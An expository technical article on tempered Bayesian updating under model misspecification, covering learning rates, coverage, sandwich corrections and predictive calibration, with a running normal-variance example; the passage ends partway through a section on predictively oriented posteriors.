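# Tempered Bayesian updating and calibrated confidence when the true world lies outside the model

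## Bayesian updating with a wrong model, and what the learning rate changes

Bayesian inference is a method for revising beliefs in the light of data. It starts from a set of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability to every data set that could turn up. Statisticians index the hypotheses by a parameter θ (the bias of a coin, say, or the average height in a population) and call the whole set the model. The prior, π(θ), is a distribution over θ that expresses how plausible each value looked before the data came in. The likelihood, p(y | θ), is the probability of the observed data y if θ were true. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the product so that it sums to one:

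p(θ | y) ∝ π(θ) × p(y | θ)

The result is the posterior, a distribution over the same hypotheses, updated on the data. The posterior predictive distribution for a new observation is the average of all the hypotheses' forecasts, each weighted by its posterior probability. Its spread comes partly from uncertainty about θ and partly from the scatter that each hypothesis predicts in single observations, which would remain even if we knew the right θ.

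### When no hypothesis is true

The usual justification for Bayes' rule assumes that one of the hypotheses generated the data. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, calls a model misspecified when no value of θ gives the true distribution of the data, and observes that analysts almost never avoid this problem. More data reduce the influence of a poor prior but generally do not correct a wrong model.

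When the model is wrong, a large sample pushes the posterior towards the least bad hypothesis, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This is the average log ratio of an observation's true probability to its probability under θ, taken over data from the true source. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The value of θ with the smallest divergence is the best-fitting parameter, which some papers call pseudo-true.

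The mechanism is easiest to see with two false hypotheses. On average, each observation raises the log posterior odds in favor of the hypothesis with the smaller divergence from the true distribution, by the gap between the two divergences. After n observations the gap has counted n times, while the prior has counted once. With a gap of 0.05 per observation, 200 observations typically multiply the odds by about e^10, or 22,000. This happens even if the favored hypothesis is a poor approximation. For richer models, convergence to the hypothesis with the smallest divergence needs extra conditions and can fail.

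Whether the best-fitting parameter is worth knowing depends on the problem. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, point out that it generally has no real-life interpretation, but that a wrong model can still get some features of the truth right. If the model is an exponential family (a class that includes the Poisson, and the normal with a known variance), the mean under the best-fitting parameter equals the true mean. Even then, the posterior can be too narrow, so that a nominal 95% interval covers its target far less than 95% of the time.

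### The learning rate

The proposed repair changes one thing in Bayes' rule. It raises the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate, before combining it with the prior:

p_η(θ | y) ∝ π(θ) × p(y | θ)^η

When η is not 1, this is a tempered posterior. Suppose the data favour one hypothesis over another by 100 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between them by 100, while updating with η = 1/2 multiplies them by 10. If the observations are independent, each counts half as much with η = 1/2, so a hundred carry the weight that fifty would under Bayes' rule.

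At η = 0 the posterior equals the prior, so nothing is learned from the data. At η = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule. Above 1 the data count for more than they do under Bayes' rule, and as η grows very large the posterior concentrates on the maximum likelihood estimate, the value of θ that makes the observed data most probable. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) describes the predictive distribution as resembling the forecast from that estimate when η is large and a forecast from the prior alone when η is small. In between, η changes how much weight each hypothesis gets in the average but not what any hypothesis predicts.

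Tempering loses a minor convenience of Bayes' rule, under which the predicted probability of two future observations together equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second after updating on the first. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, note that this product rule generally fails when η differs from 1.

"Tempered", "power", "fractional" and "generalized" posteriors are mostly different names for the same object. The exponent may be written as η, w or τ, and McLatchie and colleagues call it both a "temperature" and a "learning rate". This learning rate is unrelated to the one used in training neural networks, which is the size of a training step.

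### Posterior temperature and temperature scaling

Research on neural networks mostly uses a different dial. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, define the posterior temperature T by raising the whole product to a power:

p_T(θ | y) ∝ [π(θ) × p(y | θ)]^(1/T)

A cold posterior has T below 1 and is sharper than the one Bayes' rule gives, while a warm posterior has T above 1 and is more spread out. Lowering T therefore works like raising η, except that T also applies to the prior. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) explain in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* that setting T = 1/5 amounts to counting every observation five times and, if the prior is normal, shrinking its variance to a fifth. As T goes to zero, the posterior concentrates on the value that maximises prior times likelihood,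 whereas a very large η concentrates it on the value that maximises the likelihood alone. Under a flat prior, tempering with T and with η is equivalent, and T = 1/η.

The two research traditions also temper in opposite directions. Jewson reports that work on misspecification has mostly looked at η below 1, as a guard against overconfidence. Wenzel and colleagues found that their networks predicted better with T well below 1, which gives the data more weight than Bayes' rule does. Anyone who hopes that tempering is a general cure for wrong models has to explain both.

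Temperature scaling adjusts the outputs of one trained classifier, and is different from tempered Bayesian updating despite the similar name. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) describes the method. The network produces a score for each class, and temperature scaling multiplies all the scores by one positive constant before a standard formula turns them into probabilities. If a classifier gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a constant of 1/2 turns the odds of 9 to 1 into 3 to 1, and the probabilities into 0.75 and 0.25. The order of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same.

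The constant is fitted on a fresh set of labelled examples, as the value that makes their true labels most probable. If the classifier happens to get every example in that set right, the best fit is total confidence, which makes overconfidence worse when the set was simply too small to include any errors. Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to a 1958 test of calibration by the statistician Cox. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) made it popular for neural networks, as the simplest and often the most effective fix among those it compared. Users of language models apply the same operation for another purpose when they raise or lower the "temperature" by hand to make the text more or less random. None of these uses involves reweighting hypotheses, and there may be no prior or posterior at all.

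### Why update at all if every hypothesis is false?

Bayesian updating with a wrong model faces an old objection. A prior probability for θ is supposed to be the probability that θ is true, so if the analyst already knows that every θ is false, each should get probability zero, and Bayes' rule has nothing to update. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013) take the objection seriously in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, and quote the statistician Michael Goldstein's verdict that "there is no obvious meaning for Bayesian analysis in this case".

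They instead treat the prior as a belief about the best-fitting parameter, which exists whether or not the model is true. Data update this belief through a loss, a number that measures how badly θ fits an observation. For a statistical model the natural loss is −log p(y | θ), because the best-fitting parameter is the one that minimises its long-run average.

Choosing a posterior then becomes a decision. Among all distributions q over θ, pick the one that minimises

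(expected loss of θ under q) + (Kullback-Leibler divergence of q from the prior)

The expected loss is smaller when q fits the data better, and the divergence is smaller when q stays closer to the prior. Their sum equals the divergence of q from the distribution proportional to π(θ) × exp(−loss), plus a term that does not depend on q. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best q is that distribution. If the loss is −log p(y | θ), then exp(−loss) is the likelihood and the result is Bayes' rule. Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2019), in *Generalized Variational Inference*, credit the identity to independent discoveries by Csiszár and by Donsker and Varadhan in 1975, and by Zellner in 1988.

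Bissiri and colleagues derive the Kullback-Leibler penalty from a coherence requirement. Updating on the first half of the data and then on the second should give the same beliefs as updating on all the data at once. Within the family of divergences they consider, only Kullback-Leibler meets this requirement. The tempered posterior also meets it, provided η stays the same throughout.

Multiplying the loss by a scale η changes its weight relative to the prior, and the solution becomes the tempered posterior. The long-run minimiser of the loss stays the same, so the target of the inference does too. Bissiri and colleagues regarded the scale as open for general losses but settled for −log p(y | θ). Holmes and Walker (2017), in *Assigning a value to a power likelihood in a general Bayesian model*, treated it as a free parameter even for this loss whenever the model is wrong.

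The later position looks stronger. When the model is wrong, requiring probabilities to sum to one does not determine how to scale the log-likelihood, though a defender of η = 1 could argue that this requirement fixes its units, unlike those of an arbitrary loss. For example, two normal models with the same unknown mean and different fixed variances are both proper probability models and have the same best-fitting mean. Apart from constants, their log-likelihoods differ only by a factor, and if neither variance is right, the requirement does not determine which factor to use.

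If one accepts the sum above as the right measure of a good posterior, the argument gives a reason to update by this formula, but it does not guarantee that the resulting spread means anything. The learning rate has to be chosen on other grounds, which depend on what one wants the posterior to get right.

### Four things "calibrated" can mean

Much of the disagreement about tempering is really disagreement about this word.

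Statisticians who study parameters usually use "calibration" to mean coverage. 95% posterior intervals have correct coverage if, across many data sets drawn from the same source, 95% of the intervals contain the target. With a wrong model, the target is the best-fitting parameter value, so the intervals can have correct coverage even when that value isn't what the researcher wanted to estimate.

Predictive calibration, the sense forecasters use, means that outcomes given probability p happen a fraction p of the time. For example, it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. For continuous quantities, *Calibrating generalized predictive distributions* (Wu and Martin, 2021) expresses this in terms of limits. A bound with a stated 95% chance of exceeding the next observation should do so at least 95% of the time.

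Grünwald and van Ommen care about a third property, which they call reliability. A reliable distribution "correctly predicts how well it predicts": the average squared error it implies for its forecasts equals their actual average squared error. This equality only has to hold on average across inputs. Suppose that forecasts have no error on half of the inputs and an average squared error of 2 on the other half. A model that implies an error of 1 everywhere is reliable, even though that figure is wrong for every input.

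The last meaning concerns probabilities over rival models, such as a straight line and a curve. If both models are false, a posterior probability of 0.99 for the curve cannot be the chance that the curve is true. But we can still ask for stable beliefs, meaning probabilities that settle on the better approximation as data accumulate and do not swing from near 0 to near 1 between similar data sets.

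Fixing one of these need not fix the others. If two rival models make nearly the same forecasts, the predictions can be well calibrated while the probabilities over the models are badly wrong. Choosing η to correct coverage can also leave predictions miscalibrated, because η changes the spread of the posterior over θ but not the scatter that each hypothesis predicts in single observations. Wu and Martin warn that properties achieved for the posterior by a choice of η "do not automatically carry over" to predictions. They add that η is a tuning parameter, not an unknown fact about the world that data could reveal. Anyone using it therefore has to decide which property to tune it for.

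### A running example

A simple example of a wrong model illustrates these distinctions. An analyst wants to estimate the mean of some quantity from n = 100 observations, and assumes that they are independent and normal with unknown mean θ and variance 1. The true distribution is also normal, with mean μ, but its variance is 4. Wu and Martin use the same set-up with general variances in their 2020 comparison, and Holmes and Walker tried a similar one with 50 observations of variance 5.

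Despite the wrong variance, the best-fitting parameter is still the true mean, because the expected loss of θ is, up to a constant, ½[4 + (θ − μ)²], which is smallest at θ = μ. However, no value of θ makes the model true, because the variance is wrong for all of them.

For the prior, take a flat one that favours no value of θ. The tempered posterior is then proportional to the likelihood raised to the power η, and as a function of θ that is

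exp[−½ηn(θ − ȳ)²]

where ȳ is the average of the observations. This is the shape of a normal distribution with mean ȳ and variance 1/(ηn), which for a hundred observations is 1/(100η).

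## Theorems on uncertainty about parameters

In the running example, the posterior under Bayes' rule has a standard deviation of 0.1. It is centred on ȳ, the average of the 100 observations, which varies between data sets with a standard deviation of √(4/100) = 0.2. The analyst's 95% interval extends 0.196 to either side of ȳ. That is only 0.98 of ȳ's true standard deviation, so the interval contains μ in about 67% of data sets.

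More data do not improve coverage. With 10,000 observations the two standard deviations fall to 0.01 and 0.02, but coverage stays at 67%. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) proved in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* that the same kind of mismatch arises in a large class of wrong models, and their theorem gives its size.

### The large-sample theorem

By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior under a correct model becomes normal as data accumulate. Its centre is the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂, and its spread matches the spread of θ̂ over repeated data sets. 95% posterior intervals therefore also have 95% coverage in large samples. If the model is wrong, the posterior still becomes normal and centred at θ̂, but its spread generally differs from that of θ̂ over repeated data sets.

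The difference depends on two quantities, both evaluated at the best-fitting parameter θ*:

V = −E[∂² log p(y | θ) / ∂θ²]

Λ = Var[∂ log p(y | θ) / ∂θ]

The expectation and the variance are over the true source of the data. V is a curvature: it measures how sharply the expected log-likelihood falls as θ moves away from θ*. Λ measures how much the slope of the log-likelihood at θ* varies from one observation to the next. With several parameters, V becomes a matrix of second derivatives and Λ the covariance matrix of the slopes. For n independent observations and large n, the theorem and a standard companion result then give

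posterior ≈ Normal(θ̂, V⁻¹/n)

θ̂ over repeated data sets ≈ Normal(θ*, V⁻¹ΛV⁻¹/n)

Statisticians call V⁻¹ΛV⁻¹ the sandwich covariance, because Λ sits between two copies of V⁻¹.

With one parameter, the log-likelihood of the whole data set is roughly an upside-down parabola near θ*, with curvature nV. Its slope at θ* is the sum of n individual slopes and has mean zero and variance nΛ. The distance from θ* to the peak is the slope divided by the curvature, so θ̂ − θ* has variance nΛ/(nV)² = Λ/(nV²). The posterior variance is 1/(nV) because it depends only on the curvature, not on how far the peak would shift if the analyst collected the data again.

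If the model is true, V and Λ are equal and the two variances agree. They can also agree when the model is false. Suppose the observations in the running example had a skewed distribution with variance 1. The normal model would be false, but V and Λ would both equal 1, and the intervals for the mean would have correct coverage in large samples. So a false model distorts large-sample coverage only when V and Λ differ.

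Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem requires a single best-fitting value, a prior density that is continuous and positive around it, a log-likelihood that is close to quadratic there, and a posterior that narrows at the rate 1/√n. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (Miller, 2019) gives conditions that are easier to check and verifies them for common models, such as logistic and Poisson regression, without assuming that the model is correct. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) drops the usual smoothness conditions when the log-likelihood and the log prior are both concave.

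V has to be the curvature of the expected log-likelihood, which can differ from the curvature of the observed log-likelihood. Nava and Sigrist (2026), in *Laplace Approximations for Mixed-Effects and Gaussian Process Quantile Regression*, treat a case where this matters. The standard log-likelihood for estimating a median or another quantile is piecewise linear, so its observed second derivative is zero almost everywhere. The expected log-likelihood is still curved, in proportion to the true density of the data at the quantile.

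### Matching the spread with the learning rate

Raising the likelihood to the power η multiplies the log-likelihood by η. The peak stays at θ̂ and the curvature becomes ηnV, so the posterior variance becomes 1/(ηnV). *On the Robustness to Misspecification of α-Posteriors and Their Variational Approximations* (2021) contains a proof of the normal limit for tempered posteriors that allows both a wrong model and dependent observations. With one parameter, the posterior variance equals the true variance of θ̂ when

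η* = V/Λ

In the running example, the slope of the log-likelihood for one observation is y − θ. Its variance is 4 and the curvature is 1, so η* = 0.25. The posterior standard deviation becomes 1/√(0.25 × 100) = 0.2, the interval extends 0.392 to either side of ȳ, and coverage is 95%. For any assumed and true variance the same calculation gives

η* = (assumed variance)/(true variance)

This ratio exceeds 1 when the analyst assumes more noise than there is. If the true variance were 0.25, ȳ would have a standard deviation of 0.05, and the interval under Bayes' rule would be twice as wide as needed and cover μ more than 99.99% of the time. Setting η = 4 would restore 95% coverage. Kleijn and van der Vaart use the same model to show that coverage under Bayes' rule can come arbitrarily close to 0 or to 1. A wrong model is therefore not in itself a reason to give the data less weight.

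Dependence between observations has the same effect as a wrong variance. A clerk might enter every reading twice, and the analyst might treat the entries as independent. V does not change, but the slopes come in identical pairs, so the variance of their sum is twice what independence would give. Λ has to include this extra variance, so it doubles and η* halves, which is sensible because half of the entries carry no information.

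Two qualifications apply even with one parameter. The true variance is usually unknown, so analysts have to estimate η* from the data, and the available procedures do this with varying success. A small η also gives a fixed prior more influence, which doesn't show in the running example because the prior there is flat. This influence disappears as n grows, so it doesn't appear in the theorem.

### One number for several parameters

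Now suppose the analyst estimates two means from separate sets of 100 measurements, and assumes a standard deviation of 1 for both. The true standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. The first mean needs η = 0.25 and the second needs η = 4. With any single value, at least one set of intervals is wrong:

| η | Coverage of 95% intervals, true standard deviation 2 | Coverage of 95% intervals, true standard deviation 0.5 |
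|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1 | 67% | almost 100% |
| 4 | 38% | 95% |

Tempering gives a covariance of (ηV)⁻¹, while the true covariance is V⁻¹ΛV⁻¹. Setting these equal and multiplying both sides by V on the left and right gives V/η = Λ. So a single learning rate η works for every parameter only if Λ is proportional to V, as Tamano and Tomo (2025) state in *Location-Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors*.

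Some realistic errors satisfy this. Poisson regression is a model for counts in which the variance equals the mean. If the variance is really 1.5 times the mean for every observation, then Λ = 1.5V, and η = 1/1.5 corrects all the coefficients at once. *Calibrated Generalized Bayesian Inference* (Frazier, Drovandi and Kohn, 2023) simulated roughly this case with 20 coefficients and 1,000 observations. For the four coefficients it reports, Bayes' rule gave coverage between 88% and 93%, close to the 89% the theorem predicts. A method by Agnoletto and colleagues, which estimates the excess variance and divides the log-likelihood by it, gave 95% to 97%.

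The condition also fails when the analyst wrongly assumes constant noise, another common error. Frazier and colleagues simulated this error in a linear regression with an intercept and two slopes, where the true noise variance rises with the squares of the two inputs. The formula for η* gives 1 for the intercept and 0.6 for each slope, so the slopes should have 87.1% coverage under Bayes' rule. Over 1,000 data sets of 100 observations, coverage was 87.1% and 87.2% for the slopes and 95.7% for the intercept. Setting η = 0.6 would correct the slopes' coverage but make the intercept's intervals about 29% too wide.

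The trouble can arise even when the analyst estimates the noise variance instead of assuming it. For example, the analyst might fit a normal model with unknown mean and variance to data from a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which produces more extreme values than a normal does. The mean then requires η = 1 because the fitted variance adapts to the true one, but the variance requires η = 0.25 because extreme values make its estimate much less stable than the normal model implies.

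An analyst who still wants a single η has to decide which parameter's errors matter more. *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) reviews several formulas, one of which divides the sum of the diagonal entries of VΛ⁻¹V by the sum of the diagonal entries of V. For the two means in the table this gives η = 2.125, and intervals for the noisier mean then have only about 50% coverage. A cautious analyst would choose the smallest η required for correct coverage in any direction, which is 0.25 here. Every interval would then have at least 95% coverage, but those for the quieter mean would be four times as wide as necessary.

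### Corrections that use the full covariance

V and Λ determine the right spread, so an analyst can estimate them and correct the posterior directly. The simplest correction, which Müller proposed in 2013, replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that has the sandwich covariance. Bochkina cites two results in its favor. If the true model is unknown, no unbiased estimator can have a smaller variance than the sandwich in large samples. And Müller showed that decisions based on the corrected distribution have lower average loss over repeated data sets than those based on the original posterior.

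Frazier and colleagues object that this correction is applied after updating and assumes a normal posterior, although the theorem only guarantees normality in the limit. The correction can also put probability on impossible values, such as a negative variance. In their regression with changing noise, it gave 91% and 93% coverage for the slopes with 100 observations, but the shortfall had largely disappeared with 1,000.

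They instead change the loss from which the posterior is built. Write m̄(θ) for the average slope of the log-likelihood at θ, and W(θ) for the sample variance of the individual slopes. With one parameter, the new loss is

½ log W(θ) + n m̄(θ)² / (2W(θ))

Apart from a constant, this is minus the log density of a normal distribution for the average slope, with mean zero and variance W(θ)/n. The expected slope is zero at θ*, so θ is plausible if the average slope there is small compared with its sampling noise. In the running example, the average slope is ȳ − θ and W is the sample variance, which will be close to 4. With a flat prior, the posterior is normal around ȳ with variance close to 4/100, and the analyst does not have to choose η. In general, the new loss has curvature VΛ⁻¹V, whose inverse is the sandwich covariance.

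Frazier and colleagues prove that their posterior has correct coverage in large samples at a learning rate of 1. They assume a fixed number of parameters and a single θ* in the interior of the parameter space where the expected slope is zero. The expected slope must change smoothly near θ*, with an invertible matrix of derivatives, and the average slope at θ* must be approximately normal. W must converge to the true covariance of the slopes, so dependent observations require a different estimator. The prior must be continuous, positive at θ* and not too heavy in its tails. The original loss does not have to be differentiable everywhere.

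In the regression with changing noise, this posterior raised the coverage of the slopes from 87% to 96% and 97%. It is less precise when the model is right. With constant noise, its variances for the slopes were about 15% larger than under Bayes' rule. It also lacks the coherence that Bissiri and colleagues required, so updating in two stages can give a different answer from updating once. Another weakness is that the loss depends on the average slope of the log-likelihood, which is zero at every peak and trough. If there are several, the posterior can put weight on parameter values that fit badly.

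Tamano and Tomo keep the tempered posterior and move its draws, the random values of θ that a computer samples from it. With one parameter, they multiply each draw's distance from the posterior mean by

(standard deviation from the sandwich)/(standard deviation of the tempered posterior)

and then centre the draws on a point estimate. In the running example the factor is 2 at η = 1, 4 at η = 4, and 1 at η = 0.25. The corrected draws have a standard deviation of 0.2 in each case, so the result does not depend on η. With several parameters a matrix replaces the factor, and can stretch the posterior in one direction while shrinking it in another. For the two means in the table it would double the spread of the first and halve that of the second.

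Their proof covers all learning rates between two fixed positive bounds, including a rate chosen from the data. It assumes that the loss is smooth near the target, that its average slope there is approximately normal, and that V and Λ are invertible. It also requires consistent estimates of both matrices and a posterior probability far from the target that vanishes quickly. If part of the prior grows with the sample size, η must scale that part as well as the loss, because otherwise the target would move as η changes.

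The method was tested on 200 simulated data sets, each with 100 groups of five related observations and some contamination by large errors. As η rose from 0.01 to 100, the coverage of uncorrected 95% intervals fell from 100% to 10.5%, and their average width fell from 2.07 to 0.02. Corrected intervals had coverage between 96.5% and 97.0% throughout, and their width hardly changed.

These results weaken the case for tempering as a way to get coverage. An analyst who can estimate V and Λ well need not compress them into one number, and the corrected intervals are asymptotically the same as the standard non-Bayesian sandwich intervals. Tamano and Tomo see the remaining benefit of the correction as practical, because the corrected draws give intervals for any smooth function of the parameters without further derivation. A scalar η still has the advantages of preserving coherence and requiring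 an estimate of only one number, whereas Λ has 210 distinct entries for 20 parameters.

Neither approach carries over easily to neural networks. The theorems assume that the number of parameters stays fixed as data grow, and the coverage guarantees for ordinary intervals require a single best-fitting parameter value. Swapping two hidden units in a network, along with their connections, leaves its outputs unchanged, so the best-fitting value is never unique.

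### Correct coverage of the wrong quantity

All of these guarantees concern the best-fitting parameter. Jewson notes that a few observations that are nearly impossible under the model can change its value substantially, because −log p(y | θ) grows without limit as p(y | θ) approaches zero.

In an example from Frazier and colleagues, the analyst assumes normal data with mean θ and variance 1, but only 90% of the observations come from a normal distribution with mean −1. The rest are contamination from one with mean 5. If the analyst wants the mean of the main group, the answer is −1, but the best-fitting parameter is the overall mean, −0.4. Under Bayes' rule, 95% intervals contained −1 in 2% of data sets. A smaller η could widen the intervals until 95% of them contained −0.4, but with enough data they would still shrink around −0.4 and exclude −1. A loss that is less sensitive to outliers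 moves the best-fitting parameter close to −1, and combining it with the calibrated posterior gave 94% coverage of −1.

The simulation by Tamano and Tomo has a similar gap. The coefficient that generated the data was 2, but a penalty on large coefficients moved the target of the inference to about 0.82. The corrected intervals were about 0.19 wide and contained 0.82 in roughly 97% of data sets. An overseer who used them to judge whether the true coefficient was above 1 would almost always wrongly conclude with great confidence that it was not.

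## Theorems on predictions

To predict the next observation, the analyst in the running example uses a normal distribution with mean ȳ and variance 1 + 1/(100η), the sum of the assumed noise variance and the posterior variance of θ. This variance is 1.01 under Bayes' rule (η = 1) and only 1.04 at η = 0.25, the learning rate that gave the intervals for μ correct coverage. But the difference between the next observation and ȳ has variance 4.04, of which 4 comes from the observation's own scatter and 0.04 from the error in ȳ. A 95% predictive interval therefore contains the next observation 67% of the time at η = 1 and 68% at η = 0.25.

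With more data, η makes even less difference. At 10,000 observations the two predictive variances are 1.0001 and 1.0004, because the uncertainty about θ has almost vanished but the assumed noise variance is still 1.

### Why the learning rate stops mattering

McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) proved that, in a very large class of models, every learning rate η in any fixed range, such as 0.01 to 100, gives nearly the same predictions as data accumulate. These predictions approach the plug-in forecast, which uses only the hypothesis at the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂. The result holds whether or not the model is true.

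The proof assumes that, near the best-fitting parameter θ*, the forecast changes at most in proportion to the change in θ. Regular parametric models satisfy this smoothness condition. The proof also assumes that the posterior concentrates around θ*, meaning that the probability of values further from θ* than a multiple of some distance ε falls exponentially in nηε², where ε shrinks to zero as n grows. The estimate θ̂ must also approach θ*.

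The theorem measures the gap between two forecasts by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. With high probability, the gap between the tempered and plug-in forecasts is at most twice the larger of two errors: the error of θ̂, and the sum of ε and an exponentially small term for the posterior probability far from θ*. Within the fixed range, η affects only how fast these errors vanish.

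A tempered forecast is an average of the forecasts of individual hypotheses. Hypotheses near θ* give almost the same forecast as θ*, and those far away have almost no weight, so the average is close to the forecast from θ*. The plug-in forecast is also close to it, because θ̂ is near θ*. If the model is wrong, the forecast from θ* is wrong too, and no η in the range corrects it.

McLatchie and colleagues checked the result on 1,000 data sets drawn from a standard normal distribution, using a correct normal model. The distance between forecast and truth barely changed with η once η passed a threshold, which appeared to fall as 1/√n. With a flat prior, their formula for the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth has a very shallow minimum at η = 1. For 100 observations, the formula gives 0.00498 at η = 1, 0.00519 at η = 0.25 and 0.00500 for the plug-in forecast.

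In the next experiment, the model was still normal, but the data came from a Student t distribution with ten degrees of freedom. The effect of η again disappeared as n grew, but the distance levelled off above zero because the normal's tails are too thin. A linear regression with five coefficients gave the same pattern, even though half of the responses came from a narrow distribution around zero, unrelated to the inputs.

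### Choosing η by cross-validation

An analyst who cares about predictions might choose η by leave-one-out cross-validation. This method predicts each observation from all the others and scores each forecast by the log density it assigned to the observed value. The analyst then chooses the η with the best average score.

In the correctly specified normal example, McLatchie and colleagues found that the η chosen from a small sample was mostly either zero, which gives the forecast from the prior alone, or infinity, which gives the plug-in forecast. They call the optimisation ill-defined. If there is any chance of choosing infinity, the chosen η has infinite variance over repeated data sets.

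The divergences above explain the instability. With 100 observations, η = 1 outperforms η = 0.25 by about 0.0002 per prediction on average. The difference between their cross-validation scores has a standard deviation of about 0.002, ten times as large, so which of the two looks better is mostly due to chance.

A wrong model can produce a clear optimum for η, but that optimum may lie outside any fixed range. In the running example, the predictive variance reaches 4.04 when η = 1/304, and cross-validation would tend to find a value near 1/304. With 10,000 observations, the best value would be about 1/30,000. Such small values repair the predictions by making the analyst very uncertain about θ. At η = 1/304, the posterior standard deviation is 1.74 instead of the correct 0.2, so the intervals for μ are almost nine times too wide.

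### Where predictions still depend on η

Small samples are the clearest exception. If three coin tosses all land heads, the plug-in forecast gives tails a probability of zero. With a uniform prior on the coin's bias, the tempered forecast gives tails a probability of 1/(3η + 2), which is 20% at η = 1 and 0.3% at η = 100. In simulations of this model, McLatchie and colleagues found that η still affected the predictions for some data sets of 100 observations. A small η also helped in small samples when the prior was centred on the true value, because the prior was then a better guide than the data. The sample is also too small for the theorem to apply in Grünwald and van Ommen's simulated regression, where Bayes' rule predicts badly and a smaller η helps.

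The theorem also fails if the posterior never concentrates. Concentration depends on the effective sample size nη, so the posterior can still concentrate when η falls as data accumulate. The predictions converge as long as η falls no faster than log(n)/n. Miller and Dunson's coarsened posteriors use η = α/(α + n) for a fixed α, which falls faster than this. The effective sample size then never exceeds α, and different values of α give different predictions however much data there is. In the running example, α = 1/3 would bring the predictive variance close to 4 in every large sample, but the analyst would remain as uncertain about μ as after a third of one observation.

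The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, because they have no single θ* for the posterior to concentrate on. McLatchie and colleagues state that their assumptions never hold for Bayesian neural networks. So the improvement that Wenzel and colleagues found with cold posteriors doesn't contradict the theorem. It is also unclear which hierarchical models, whose parameters have distributions with parameters of their own, meet the assumptions.

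### Tempering the forecast as well as the posterior

If the assumed noise is at fault, the learning rate can act on it directly. Wu and Martin describe a predictive distribution that uses η twice, once in the posterior and once in the density of the new outcome:

f(y_new) ∝ ∫ p(y_new | θ)^η p_η(θ | y) dθ

Raising a normal density with variance 1 to the power 0.25 and rescaling it gives a normal density with variance 4. In the running example, the tempered posterior adds 0.04, so this twice-tempered predictive has exactly the right variance, 4.04.

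Wu and Martin adopted a simpler version, which tempers the outcome density but keeps the posterior from Bayes' rule. It gives a variance of 4.01. They argue that errors in the posterior's spread matter little for prediction because the posterior concentrates anyway, whereas the error in the outcome density remains. The simpler version also takes less computation because it doesn't require recomputing the posterior for each η.

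| Predictive distribution in the running example | Variance | Coverage of 95% interval | Expected divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 1.01 | 67% | 0.81 |
| Posterior tempered with η = 0.25 | 1.04 | 68% | 0.77 |
| Outcome density tempered with η = 0.25 | 4.01 | 95% | 0.005 |
| Both tempered with η = 0.25 | 4.04 | 95% | 0.005 |

To choose η without knowing the true variance, Wu and Martin resample the data with replacement many times. For each resampled data set, they compute an upper prediction limit and the fraction of the original observations that fall below it. They then adjust η until the average fraction matches the stated level. In a normal example where the ideal η was 0.4, the values chosen from 100 observations averaged 0.425, and the resulting 95% limits had 95.2% coverage. Wu and Martin support the method with heuristic arguments and simulations like this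 one, but they did not prove that it achieves calibration.

The same η corrects both the parameter intervals and the predictions here because both errors come from the wrong variance. In general, one η may not correct both. In the earlier example of the clerk who enters every reading twice, the intervals for the mean need η = 1/2 if the assumed noise variance is correct. But tempering the outcome density by 1/2 would double that variance, and a 95% predictive interval would then contain the next reading about 99.4% of the time.

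Tempering the outcome density corrects the whole forecast only if the truth has the same shape as a power of the best-fitting density. For a normal model, this means that the truth must also be normal with the right centre. Wu and Martin work out what happens when it isn't. They fit a normal model with unknown mean and variance to data from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. In large samples, the η that puts the upper prediction limit in the right place is

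η = 2 × [z / log(2α)]²

where α is the stated chance of exceeding the limit and z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. The formula gives 1.27 for a 90% limit, 1.02 for a 95% limit and 0.71 for a 99% limit. An analyst who sets η = 0.71 to get the 99% limit right will find that the 90% limit covers about 94% of outcomes. With a gamma model and log-normal data, the three levels needed average values of 0.67, 0.51 and 0.32. Choosing η separately for each level raised coverage from 87%, 88% and 94% to 91%, 94% and 99%.

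Rescaling a predictive distribution that has the wrong shape can give an overseer one correct limit, such as a loss that should be exceeded only 1% of the time, but not the correct probability of every outcome. In a regression, a single η also rescales the noise by the same factor at every input. If the true noise varies across inputs, coverage can be correct on average while the intervals are too narrow for some inputs and too wide for others.

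### Why a mixture of wrong hypotheses can predict better

Another approach keeps the hypotheses and changes how the weight is divided among them. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and a label that is 0 or 1. The label is always 1 if x₁ is positive and x₂ is negative, and always 0 if the signs are the other way round. If both inputs have the same sign, the two labels are equally likely. The model is logistic regression, which draws one straight boundary between the classes.

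No single boundary fits these data, but an equal mixture of two hypotheses gives the correct probabilities of 0, 1 and 1/2. One hypothesis predicts 1 whenever x₁ is positive, and the other predicts 1 whenever x₂ is negative. They agree wherever the label is certain and disagree wherever it is random. With 1,000 observations, the posterior from Bayes' rule concentrated on one boundary and gave overconfident predictions in the random regions. A posterior built for prediction spread its weight over several boundaries and came close to the true probabilities.

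Bayes' rule misses such mixtures because of how it scores a distribution q over hypotheses. In the optimisation described by Bissiri and colleagues, the data enter through the average loss of the individual hypotheses:

average over q of [−log p(y | θ)]

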